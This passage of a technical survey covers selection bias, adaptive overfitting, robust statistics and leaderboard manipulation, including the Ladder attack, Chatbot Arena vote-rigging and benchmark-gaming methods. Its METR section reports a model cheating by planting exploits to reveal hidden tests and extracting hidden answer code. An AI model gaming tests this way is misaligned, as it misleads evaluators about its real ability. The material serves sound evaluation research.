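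Under P, the chosen candidate's error X_T averages zero and is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, because it is a mixture of errors with both properties. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which gave the bound for KL budgets, therefore gives

bias = E_Q[X_T] ≤ σ√(2I).

A choice among k candidates can carry at most log k nats of information about the metric's errors, so the bias from picking the highest-scoring one is at most σ√(2 log k), where σ is the scale of the error. On a test of 10,000 questions marked right or wrong, σ is at most half a percentage point, so picking the highest-scoring of 100 models inflates the reported score by at most 1.52 percentage points. If all 100 are equally good, get half the questions right and err independently, the inflation averages 1.25 points.

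The bound is smaller when the choice depends less on luck, as the next table shows for 100 candidates.

| How someone chooses | Information, at most (nats) | Limit on the bias (rounded up) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any scores | 0 | 0 |
| The top scorer, when one candidate is so good that it wins 99 percent of the time | 0.10 | 0.46σ |
| At random from the ten top scorers | 2.30 | 2.15σ |
| The top scorer, when all are equally good | 4.61 | 3.04σ |

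Picking at random from the top ten is a form of quantilization, and its limit depends only on the fraction kept. When the top scorer is picked from equal candidates, the earlier best-of-n formula gives a slightly tighter limit of 2.69σ, because it counts only the information the choice gives about the chosen candidate's own error.

Information about other candidates' errors can make the bound very loose. Russo and Zou describe an analyst who uses the first candidate's error to decide which of the others to report. The choice contains a lot of information about the errors as a whole. But if the errors are independent, the choice contains no information about the reported candidate's own error, and the bias is zero.

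A choice can also depend heavily on the data without depending on the errors. Suppose medical researchers measure many biomarkers, keep the one that varies most between patients, and report its average. If the measurements are normally distributed, the variance in a sample is independent of the error in its average, so choosing this way doesn't bias the reported average.

As with KL budgets, the bound needs light tails. Russo and Zou give a version for somewhat heavier, sub-exponential errors. *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) extends the approach to errors with only a few finite moments by replacing mutual information with other measures of dependence and concludes that the right measure depends on the tails.

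The assumption that each candidate's error averages zero is more restrictive. It fits errors that would change if someone repeated the measurement, such as luck in which questions appear on a test. An automatic grader that overvalues a certain phrase will do so again on a fresh test, so this error is part of the candidate's expected score, and the bound doesn't cover it. An information bound therefore complements the earlier bounds on systematic error but can't replace them.

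### Repeated scoring and the Ladder

Many optimisers use the score of each submission to design the next one, rather than choosing from a fixed list. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. Smith (2017) reviews the field in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, and its main principle is that limiting the information revealed by earlier analyses limits the bias of later ones. One way to limit this information is to give answers with short descriptions, a method that *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) traces to Dwork and colleagues.

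A test with 10,000 questions has 10,001 possible scores, so each exact score reveals at most 13.3 bits, or 9.2 nats. A hundred scores reveal at most 921 nats, which limits the bias of the optimiser's next submission to 21.5 percentage points, compared with 1.52 percentage points for picking the best of 100 models fixed in advance.

Adaptive optimisers can exploit a leaderboard this way. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competitions where participants predict hidden labels that are each 0 or 1. The attacker submits many random guesses, keeps those that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote of them for each label. The vote adds up the kept guesses' small advantages over chance. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 random submissions, the combined guess matches about 61 percent of the labels on the leaderboard. It matches only 50 percent of labels that the leaderboard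 doesn't use, because the attacker has learned nothing about the task.

This attack uses only whether each score beat chance, which is one bit per score. The information bound for 1,000 bits allows a bias of 29 percentage points, while the attack produces 11. Both biases grow in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of labels. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, rounded scores to five decimal places, which is far too fine to stop the attack.

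Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism reveals much less. It compares each submission's score with the best score reported so far. If the new score is higher by more than a fixed step η, the Ladder reports it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the participant learns only that the submission did not beat that score by more than η.

The proof counts how many different histories a participant could see. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so there can be only about 1/η improvements. Describing a history requires only the round and the new score for each improvement, because the reported score stays the same in every other round. After t rounds this takes at most

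B = (1/η + 2) log₂(4t/η)

bits. For any fixed strategy, the participant can therefore reach at most 2^B different submissions. The chance that a given submission's measured score is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n), and adding up these chances over all reachable submissions gives at most 2^(B+1)e^(−2ε²n). When this total is small, the reported best score is within ε + η of the true one.

A smaller step rounds scores more finely but reveals more information. The best compromise gives an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n labels. With 10,000 labels, the theorem guarantees with 95 percent confidence that the reported best score is within about 16 percentage points of the truth after 1,000 submissions, and within about 19 after a million. These bounds are loose, but they grow very slowly with the number of submissions. On a leaderboard with exact scores, 10,001 submissions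 that change one label at a time would reveal every label.

No method can reduce the error below order √(log k/n), even for submissions fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt leave open whether any method can close the gap between this lower bound and the Ladder's guarantee. The Ladder doesn't estimate the score of every submission. Earlier results showed that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can estimate every score accurately for many more than n² adaptive submissions.

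Another version of the Ladder needs no fixed step and reports a new score when the improvement exceeds its estimated standard error. In a simulated attack with 4,000 labels, its bias was no more than one would expect from luck among k random guesses. Blum and Hardt also reran a Kaggle photo-quality competition with 1,785 submissions. The new rankings differed only slightly from Kaggle's, and the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so this test mainly shows that the Ladder does not harm honest participants.

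A participant with many accounts can collect a separate history from each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest attaching a separate Ladder to each rank in the table instead of to each team, which removes the need to know who owns which account.

Alternatively, the organiser can score every submission but add random noise to each answer. Russo and Zou prove that with normal errors and suitable noise, the error after k adaptive questions on a sample of size n grows like k^(1/4)/√n. Without noise, it can grow like √(k/n). For 10,000 questions on a sample of 10,000, these rates are 0.1 and 1, ignoring constants. Each answer reveals some information about the sample, and these amounts add up, so the organiser can set a limit on the total in advance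 and stop answering when it is reached.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on 2 million of these comparisons and found that some companies tested several private variants of a model before publishing the rating of one. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including the leaderboard for vision models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard.

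Two identical copies of a model were submitted under different names to test the effect of luck. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company exploits ordinary noise when it publishes only its highest score. The copies' margins of error were roughly ±21 points. If these are 95 percent intervals, the standard deviation of the error is about 11 points. Choosing the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would then inflate the rating by about 22 points on average, and the information bound limits this average to about 28.

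The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect in practice. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' simulation gave larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the simulation's result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily.

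Part of any gain from choosing among different variants is real, because some variants are better than others. Only choosing among identical copies isolates the bias. The 38-point difference between the two larger variants could be any mixture of real improvement and bias.

Fresh votes are free of selection bias because people cast them after the company chose which variant to release. If a rating pools 2,000 votes from before the choice with 2,000 from after it, about half the bias remains. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the leaderboard's policy as of April 2026, still lets every company test several variants privately. Arena marks a privately tested model's rating as preliminary until enough fresh votes have come in.

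New votes can't remove the bias that arises when an optimiser learns what voters systematically overrate. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena questions. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent increased the win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not carry over to the leaderboard.

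### How much true reward a set of comparisons can buy

The optimiser also has limited information about the true objective, which restricts how much it can achieve. Reward models usually learn from comparisons in which a person says which of two answers is better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much true reward a system can gain from M such comparisons and a KL budget of K nats.

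In their model, the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. Somebody chooses the pairs to compare without knowing the rewards, and the base system also picks answers without knowing them. The average gain in true reward over the base system is then at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

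One half of the proof uses the KL budget, K. Training changes only how the system chooses the answer, so the trained system's joint distribution of rewards, comparisons, prompt and chosen answer has a KL divergence of at most K from the base system's. Under the base system, the reward of the chosen answer has the same light tails as any other reward, because the choice doesn't depend on the reward. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then limits the gain to σ√(2K).

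The other half deals with the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. They say nothing about any other answer, because rewards are independent, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt. Let Z be the amount by which the best of these exceeds the average reward, or zero if none does. The gain is at most E[Z]. The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, so for any t > 0,

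E[e^{tZ}] ≤ 1 + 2pM e^{t²σ²/2} ≤ (1 + 2pM) e^{t²σ²/2}.

Taking logarithms, using Jensen's inequality and dividing by t gives

E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

and the best choice of t turns the right-hand side into σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This is nearly the limit for picking the best of 2pM candidates.

With p = 0.01, 30,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most about 3.6σ, and 300,000 raise this limit only to about 4.2σ. With 300,000 comparisons, increasing the KL budget beyond 8.7 nats doesn't raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a KL budget of about log(pM).

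For fixed p and large K and M, a system can come within a factor of about √2 of the limit. If the comparisons cover every pair among about √(2M) answers, they reveal the complete ranking of those answers. A system that uses this ranking gains about σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when K and p√(2M) are both large. The limit also holds when the people comparing answers make random mistakes.

The theorem limits the true gain but not the bias. In the construction that nearly reaches the limit, the proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons. This proxy has no bias however strongly a system optimises it, because its average always equals the average true reward. Another proxy fitted to the same comparisons could have any amount of bias without changing the limit on the true gain. However, the theorem can give a minimum bias. If the proxy, measured on the same scale, rises by 6σ when the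 limit on the true gain is 4.2σ, at least 1.8σ of the rise is bias.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. The reward model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and they trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true reward each proxy reached at any n.

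A straight line in √(log M) explained 97 to 99 percent of the variance in these peaks when the comparisons contained no mistakes, and 95 to 96 percent when about a third of them contained random mistakes. Lines in M or √M fitted much worse. Results were similar with the exponential weighting that is optimal under a KL penalty instead of best-of-n.

The evidence for the square root is weaker than it looks from these percentages. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in log M fitted about as well as the square root, and slightly better when the comparisons contained mistakes. The two are hard to tell apart because √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the range tested and is almost a straight line in log M there. For the two larger proxies, statistical tests favoured the square root when the comparisons contained no mistakes. The experiment also departs from the theorem's assumptions,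 since real reward models generalise to answers that nobody has compared. The results are stronger evidence for slow growth with the amount of data than for the model behind the formula.

### When to stop optimising

Aouad and colleagues could find each peak because they had access to the true reward. A developer who can measure true reward only occasionally needs to know how it might change between and beyond the measurements. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give conditions under which the average true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation gets stronger. Under these conditions, it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

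The conditions concern how the optimised distribution changes with a strength parameter θ, such as the n in best-of-n. For any two strengths, the ratio of the stronger distribution's density to the weaker one's must increase with the proxy score. The rate at which the log density changes with θ must also be continuous and increase with the score. Best-of-n and exponential weighting by the proxy score both meet these conditions. For best-of-n, the density at rank u is nu^(n−1), so the log density changes with n at a rate of 1/n + log u, which increases with u.

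Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose that answers of rank u have an average true reward of 4.1u − 7.5u² + 4u³. This is never negative for ranks between 0 and 1, but best-of-n gives the following averages:

| n | 1 | 2 | 8 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.550 | 0.583 | 0.554 | 0.590 |

The average rises, falls and rises again because the true reward itself changes direction twice as the rank increases, and best-of-n shifts weight smoothly from lower ranks to higher ones. For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the rank increases. A developer therefore needs some evidence about the proxy as well as the right method of optimisation.

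When the conclusion holds, a developer who sees a rise followed by a fall has passed the best stopping point and need not test stronger optimisation. If the rise continues, the best stopping point may still lie ahead.

Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, an algorithm that estimates the best selection strength from answers with both proxy and true rewards. For best-of-n, the same judged answers can be used for every n, because changing n only changes the weight on each proxy-score rank. But with 1,000 judged answers, best-of-100 puts 63 percent of its weight on the ten with the highest proxy scores, so a few unusual judgements can change the estimate of the best n.

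Choosing when to stop optimising also means selecting among noisy scores. If a developer estimates the true reward at ten optimisation strengths and picks the highest estimate, that estimate can overstate the true reward by up to 2.15 times the scale of its error. Judging a fresh sample of answers at the chosen strength gives an estimate without this bias.

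## Corrupted data and worst-case bias in robust statistics

A developer who judges a fresh sample of answers relies on the judgements being genuine, but some graders may have clicked at random, or somebody may have altered the records. Robust statisticians study how far a summary of the data, such as an average, can move when part of the data is wrong. They limit the fraction of bad data to ε and usually assume nothing about what the bad data look like.

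### Two kinds of adversary

Peter Huber introduced the classic model in 1964. Each data point comes from the true distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution G with probability ε, so the data follow

(1 − ε)P + εG.

In Huber's contamination model, the adversary chooses G, the distribution of bad points, in advance and can only add points. In the strong contamination model, which Kamath (2025) compares with Huber's in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, the adversary sees the whole sample and then replaces any fraction ε of it, so it can delete the lowest scores as well as insert high ones. The strong model also covers uncorrupted data from a distribution within total variation distance ε of the one the evaluator assumed.

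### Influence function, maximum bias and breakdown point

Let T be a statistic such as the mean or the median. Its influence function at x is

lim (T((1 − ε)P + εδₓ) − T(P))/ε as ε → 0,

where δₓ puts all its probability on the value x. This is the rate at which the statistic moves when a tiny fraction of the data moves to x. For the mean it is x − μ, where μ is the mean under P, so a more extreme value always has more influence. For the median it is 1/(2p(m)) when x lies above the median m, and minus that when x lies below, where p(m) is the density of the data at m. With standard normal data this is ±1.25, whether x is 1 or a million.

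The maximum bias B(ε) is the largest shift in an estimate that contaminating a fraction ε of the data can cause, and the breakdown point is the smallest ε at which B(ε) becomes infinite. For standard normal data, putting all the contamination at x shifts the mean by εx. Since x can be any number, the mean's maximum bias is infinite for every positive ε and its breakdown point is zero. In a finite sample, a single bad point can shift the mean by any amount.

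The median moves furthest when all the contamination lies far to one side. If it lies to the right, only genuine data fall below the new median b, so (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, where Φ(b) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below b. Hence

B(ε) = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

An adversary who can replace data does more damage by moving points from below the median to far above it. The new median b then satisfies Φ(b) − ε = 1/2, so the maximum bias is Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε).

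| Fraction ε | Mean, either adversary | Median, Huber's model | Median, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | unlimited | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | unlimited | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | unlimited | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 0.45 | unlimited | 1.34 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, argue that maximum bias describes an estimator better than the breakdown point does, though statisticians often neglect it because it is hard to derive. They call the slope of maximum bias at ε = 0 the contamination sensitivity, where ε is the fraction of contaminated data. For the median in Huber's model, this slope is 1.25, which is also the largest value of the median's influence function. Multiplying the slope by ε gives an estimated bias of 0.125 at ε = 0.1, close to the true 0.14. The estimate is 0.38 instead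 of 0.57 at ε = 0.3, and 0.63 at ε = 0.5, where the true bias is unbounded. The influence function therefore approximates maximum bias well only when contamination is light.

### Why the median has the smallest maximum bias

Huber proved that no equivariant location estimator has a smaller maximum bias than the median. An estimator is equivariant if adding a constant to every data point adds the same constant to the estimate. This condition excludes estimators such as one that always returns 0, which has no bias on standard normal data but is useless for data centred anywhere else.

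Suppose the genuine data are normal with variance 1 and their centre is either −b or b, where b is the median's maximum bias. A new curve is formed by taking the higher of the two normal densities at each point and multiplying it by 1 − ε. The area under this curve is (1 − ε) × 2Φ(b), which equals 1 for this value of b, so the curve is a probability density. It is never lower than 1 − ε times either normal density, so contaminating either population could produce it. Nobody who sees data from this distribution can tell whether the true centre is −b or b, even with unlimited data. Any estimate is at least b away from one of them. An equivariant estimator has the same maximum bias wherever the centre is, so its maximum bias is at least b.

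The same argument works when the adversary replaces data points. A common distribution within total variation distance ε of both populations exists whenever 2Φ(b) − 1 ≤ 2ε, and the largest such b is again the median's maximum bias. No equivariant estimator can have a breakdown point above one half, because an adversary who controls half the data can make it a shifted copy of the genuine half.

### What the median costs

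On clean normal data, the median needs about 1.57 times as many points as the mean to reach the same precision. With 100 points, the median's standard error is about 0.125, similar to its maximum bias at ε = 0.1. Collecting a million points would nearly eliminate the sampling error but would not reduce the bias. Kamath writes the error of robust estimators as two terms, one for sampling and one for contamination. For the median, the sampling term is of order 1/√n and the contamination term is of order ε.

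The median also estimates a different quantity from the mean when data are skewed. In the grader example, the average error is 0.1 but the median error is 0, and it stays at 0 until about half the answers are flawed. An evaluator who used the median would not notice if an optimiser raised the share of flawed answers to 40 percent, even though the average error would have risen to 4 points.

Worst-case bias can grow with the number of dimensions in the data. Suppose an evaluator records 100 independent, normally distributed scores for each outcome and takes the median of each score separately. At ε = 0.1, Huber's adversary can shift every median by 0.14 at once, which moves the combined estimate a distance of 1.4. Tukey's median avoids this growth by choosing the point that lies deepest in the data from every direction, but computing it is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known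 or expected. According to Kamath, every method before 2016 either took too long in high dimensions or had an error that grew with the dimension. Newer algorithms avoid both problems for normal data by using the fact that contamination can move the mean far only if it also makes the variance unusually large in some direction.

An estimate can also stay close to the truth after tampering but move far relative to its sampling error. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how far an estimate moves from its value on the clean sample. For the median of n normal data points, the usual guarantee allows one bad point to cause a shift of order 1/√n, but the actual shift is only of order 1/n, or about 0.025 when n is 100.

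They also consider a very weak adversary who replaces a random fraction ε of the data with fresh draws from the same distribution. This moves the average of n scores by about √(2ε/n) standard deviations, or 0.0045 standard deviations for 10,000 scores and ε = 0.1. An evaluator who reruns a tenth of a test and sees a change of this size has no reason to suspect tampering.

### Pass rates and identification intervals

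The median of a set of passes and failures shows only whether at least half were passes, so evaluators usually report the average, which is the pass rate. Each result is 0 or 1, so the bias in the pass rate is bounded. Changing εn of n results changes their sum by at most εn and the pass rate by at most ε.

An evaluator who sees the final pass rate has to infer the true rate from it. The economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski worked out in 1995 which true values are compatible with partly bad data. An interval is sharp if it contains exactly those values. If the observed pass rate is r and at most a fraction ε of the records are wrong, the true rate lies between r − ε and r + ε, with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. With r = 60 percent and ε = 10 percent, it lies between 50 and 70 percent. More data of the same quality would not narrow this interval, whereas a confidence interval shrinks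 as the sample grows.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey, explains that Horowitz and Manski distinguished two cases. In the corrupted case, errors may depend on the true results, which gives the interval just described. In the contaminated case, errors occur independently of the true results, so the genuine records are representative, and the pass rate among them lies between (r − ε)/(1 − ε) and r/(1 − ε). In the same example, that is 55.6 to 66.7 percent.

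In the contaminated case, Horowitz and Manski could bound the mean of unbounded data. The lowest possible true mean is the average of the data after deleting the highest fraction ε, and the highest possible is the average after deleting the lowest fraction ε. Statisticians call a distribution resilient when such deletions barely move its mean. If the observed data look standard normal and ε is 0.1, the true mean lies between −0.195 and 0.195. These bounds are compatible with the mean's infinite maximum bias because they depend on the observed data. If an adversary had put a tenth of the data at one million, the interval would run from about 0 to about 111,000. It would still contain the true mean, and the evaluator could see from its width how uncertain that mean is.

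When the evaluator knows which results are unusable, and these make up a fraction p of the total, the overall pass rate lies between (1 − p)γ and (1 − p)γ + p, where γ is the pass rate among the usable results. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) gives the corresponding interval for the difference between two treatments in a medical trial, and the width of that interval is the sum of the two unusable fractions. By the same formula, if 5 percent of each of two models' results are unusable, an evaluator can only narrow the difference in their pass rates to an interval 10 percentage points wide.

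Horowitz and Manski also defined a breakdown point for identification, which is the share of bad data at which the interval covers every logically possible value. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) reports that for the τ-th quantile with missing data, this breakdown point is the larger of τ and 1 − τ. For the 90th percentile, the data exclude some values until 90 percent of the records are missing, but an adversary who fills in the missing values can push the estimate up without limit once 10 percent are missing. Later work extended the idea to any claim by finding how much of the data can be bad before the claim no longer holds. If one model passes 60 percent of tasks and another 52 percent, the claim that the first is better holds as long as less than 4 percent of each model's records are wrong.

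### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 had unusable results of this kind. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model put exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

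A cheating run doesn't show whether the model could have done the task legitimately, so the legitimate result is in effect missing. METR arrived at its three estimates by counting such runs as successes, counting them as failures, and leaving them out.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
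| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Counting every cheating run as a failure, or every one as a success, gives the nearest equivalent to the two ends of a Horowitz–Manski interval. These figures are not strict limits, because METR estimates the horizon from how success varies with task length, and some mixture of successes and failures could produce an estimate outside them. Discarding the runs gives a figure in between, but this is valid only if the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of similar length. That assumption would fail if models cheat most on the tasks they find hardest, as they may well do.

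The horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 percent, so a much smaller change in pass rates can produce the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours. Suppose success falls by 5 percentage points each time task length doubles. Raising all the success rates by 23 points would then move the crossing point by 4.6 doublings, enough to turn 11.3 hours into 270. Bad results can't move a pass rate by more than their share of all results, but this limit doesn't apply to a horizon calculated from pass rates.

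METR has a different reason to distrust each figure. It usually counts cheating as failure, but the result then depends heavily on which attempts it detects. The highest figure lies well outside the range its tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several long tasks that would have been informative, which explains the very wide interval. The interval idea also covers only detected cheating. All three treatments count undetected cheating as success, so the true horizon could be below 11.3 hours.

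The share of bad data depends partly on the test. METR believes its prompts and the exact wording of task instructions can affect how often models cheat. It relied instead on the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

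### How few votes change a ranking

A ranking can change abruptly when the scores behind it hardly move. Chatbot Arena's ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which model i beats model j with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))),

where θᵢ and θⱼ are the two ratings. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model, in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. Trying every subset of votes would take far too long. They used an influence-function approximation to estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most, and then recalculated the ratings exactly.

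Removing 2 of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models on Chatbot Arena. In those two votes, the runner-up had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results like these have the most influence because a vote affects the ratings in proportion to the difference between its result and the predicted probability. When a model has a 90 percent chance of winning, a loss moves its rating nine times as far as a win.

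*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the search to votes that an adversary reverses or adds. The table gives the fewest changes that each group of researchers found would replace the top-ranked model or team.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Removals, Huang and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
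|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,800 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |

All these numbers are upper limits on the smallest change needed, because a better search might find a smaller set. The search and other details of the analysis can greatly change the result, as with the 18 and 179 removals for WebDev Arena. Adding 9 votes to the Chatbot Arena data also changed the top model, even when each added vote had to go to the model with the higher rating.

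MT-bench was much more stable than the other sets of AI comparisons. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions, whereas the arenas rely on questions and votes from the public. They found no consistent difference between human and AI judges.

When removing two votes changes the leader, the top two models were practically tied, so their order carried little information to begin with. If a model has taken part in 2,000 fairly even comparisons, losing one that it had a 90 percent chance of winning lowers its rating by about 0.3 points on Arena's scale. Two such losses lower it by about 0.6 points, whereas the ratings of the two identical models on Chatbot Arena differed by 17 points through chance alone. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter criterion, which required the lower-ranked model to overtake the higher one by more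 than the margin of error. Meeting it took 13 times as many changes on average, although in several datasets changing at most 5 percent of the votes was still enough. Random changes hardly affected the overall order.

### What vote rigging takes

An attacker on a live leaderboard has a harder task than an analyst who can pick the most damaging votes afterwards, because the answers are anonymous and the attacker must first work out which models wrote them. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that simple classifiers based on word counts recognised a chosen model's answers with over 95 percent accuracy for most models tested. In simulations on past Chatbot Arena data, the attacker voted only when the classifier detected the chosen model.

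Raising the second-ranked model to first took 696 votes, and raising the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127. But the chosen model appeared so rarely that these attacks required 45,000 and 206,000 interactions with the site. The researchers worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on defences. The site already had bot protection, vote limits and detection of malicious users, and the developers were adding logins and further checks for bots. The developers knew of no real attempts at manipulation at the time.

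*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can use every vote to promote a chosen model. The Bradley–Terry model estimates all ratings jointly, so a vote between two other models can still help the chosen one, for instance by lowering the rating of the model just above it. In simulations, adding 20,000 such votes to about 1.7 million past ones raised models by about 10 places on average, compared with about 4 when the attacker voted only in comparisons that involved the chosen model. These simulations assumed that the attacker knew the identity of every model. When the attacker could not identify the models in half the comparisons, the gain in one test fell to 4 to 6 places.

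One defence is to discard votes that contradict a strong past record. Min and colleagues discarded any win over a model that had a predicted chance of winning above 70 percent. The rigged model still rose by 6 or 7 places, because an attacker can gain a lot from plausible results. Such a filter also discards genuine upsets.

### Gaming tasks instead of votes

Many benchmarks instead rank models by combining their scores on a fixed set of tasks, and a developer can raise a model's scores by training it on the test questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) took each model on a leaderboard and calculated the fewest tasks that a developer would have to game in this way to rank it first. They reported the median across all the models.

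| Way of combining scores | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks and 4,507 models | MMLU, 57 subjects and 22 models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 13 tasks (54%) | 16 subjects (28%) |
| Median score | 12 tasks (50%) | not listed here |
| Average share of rivals beaten | 22 tasks (92%) | 44.5 subjects (78%) |

The median gives no better protection than the average on BIG-Bench Hard, despite its much higher breakdown point. A high breakdown point prevents the aggregate score from moving without limit, but scores on these tasks are bounded anyway, and a moderate change is enough to take first place. An optimiser that games half of the tasks can control the median.

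The average share of rivals beaten is harder to rig than the average score, because the leader's share is usually close to the maximum already. Suppose the leader beats 95 percent of its rivals on an average task, and the model that the developer wants to promote beats 50 percent. Gaming a task raises that model's share on it to at most 100 percent, so the developer has to game 90 percent of the tasks to catch up. If the leader's average score were 75 percent and the other model's were 50, perfect scores on half of the tasks would be enough, because each would be 25 points above the leader's average and make up for a task that is 25 points below it.

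## How optimisation and data contamination correspond

Deleting bad records and selecting high scores are the same operation at different strengths, so some results carry over from one theory to the other. Robust statisticians usually consider contamination of a few percent of the data, whereas an optimiser may keep only one outcome in a hundred.

### Deletion and selection

Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, call a distribution (ρ, ε)-resilient if deleting any part of it with total probability at most ε moves its mean by at most ρ. After a deletion, the remaining probabilities have to add up to 1 again, so each grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ε). The new distribution R therefore satisfies

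R(x) ≤ P(x)/(1 − ε),

which is a density-ratio cap with q = 1 − ε.

Conversely, a deletion can produce any R that obeys this cap. The deletion keeps each outcome x with probability (1 − ε)R(x)/P(x), which the cap ensures is at most 1. The kept outcomes make up a fraction 1 − ε of the total and have the distribution R. For a statistician worried about losing 1 percent of the data, the cap is about 1.01. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 deletes 99 percent of its reference distribution, so its cap is 100.

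A simple identity connects mild deletion with severe selection. Sort outcomes by their error X and split them into the top fraction q and the rest. Let the average error be μ + B in the top fraction and μ − D in the rest. The overall average is μ, so qB = (1 − q)D, or

B = D(1 − q)/q.

B is the worst-case bias under a cap of 1/q, which equals the expected shortfall minus the mean. D is how far the average error falls when a statistician deletes the top fraction q of errors. In the grader example with q = 0.01, deleting the flawed answers lowers the average error by 0.1, and selecting them raises it by 9.9, 99 times as much. The curve of B against q therefore describes both selection and deletion.

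Steinhardt and colleagues use this identity to show that a distribution is (ρ, ε)-resilient exactly when the averages of its top and bottom ε-fractions both lie within ρ(1 − ε)/ε of the mean. An evaluator who knows that the errors are (ρ, ε)-resilient can bound the bias by ρ(1 − ε)/ε when the density ratio is capped at 1/ε. But the factor (1 − ε)/ε also multiplies any mistake in ρ, so at ε = 0.01, underestimating ρ by 0.01 points makes the bound 0.99 points too low.

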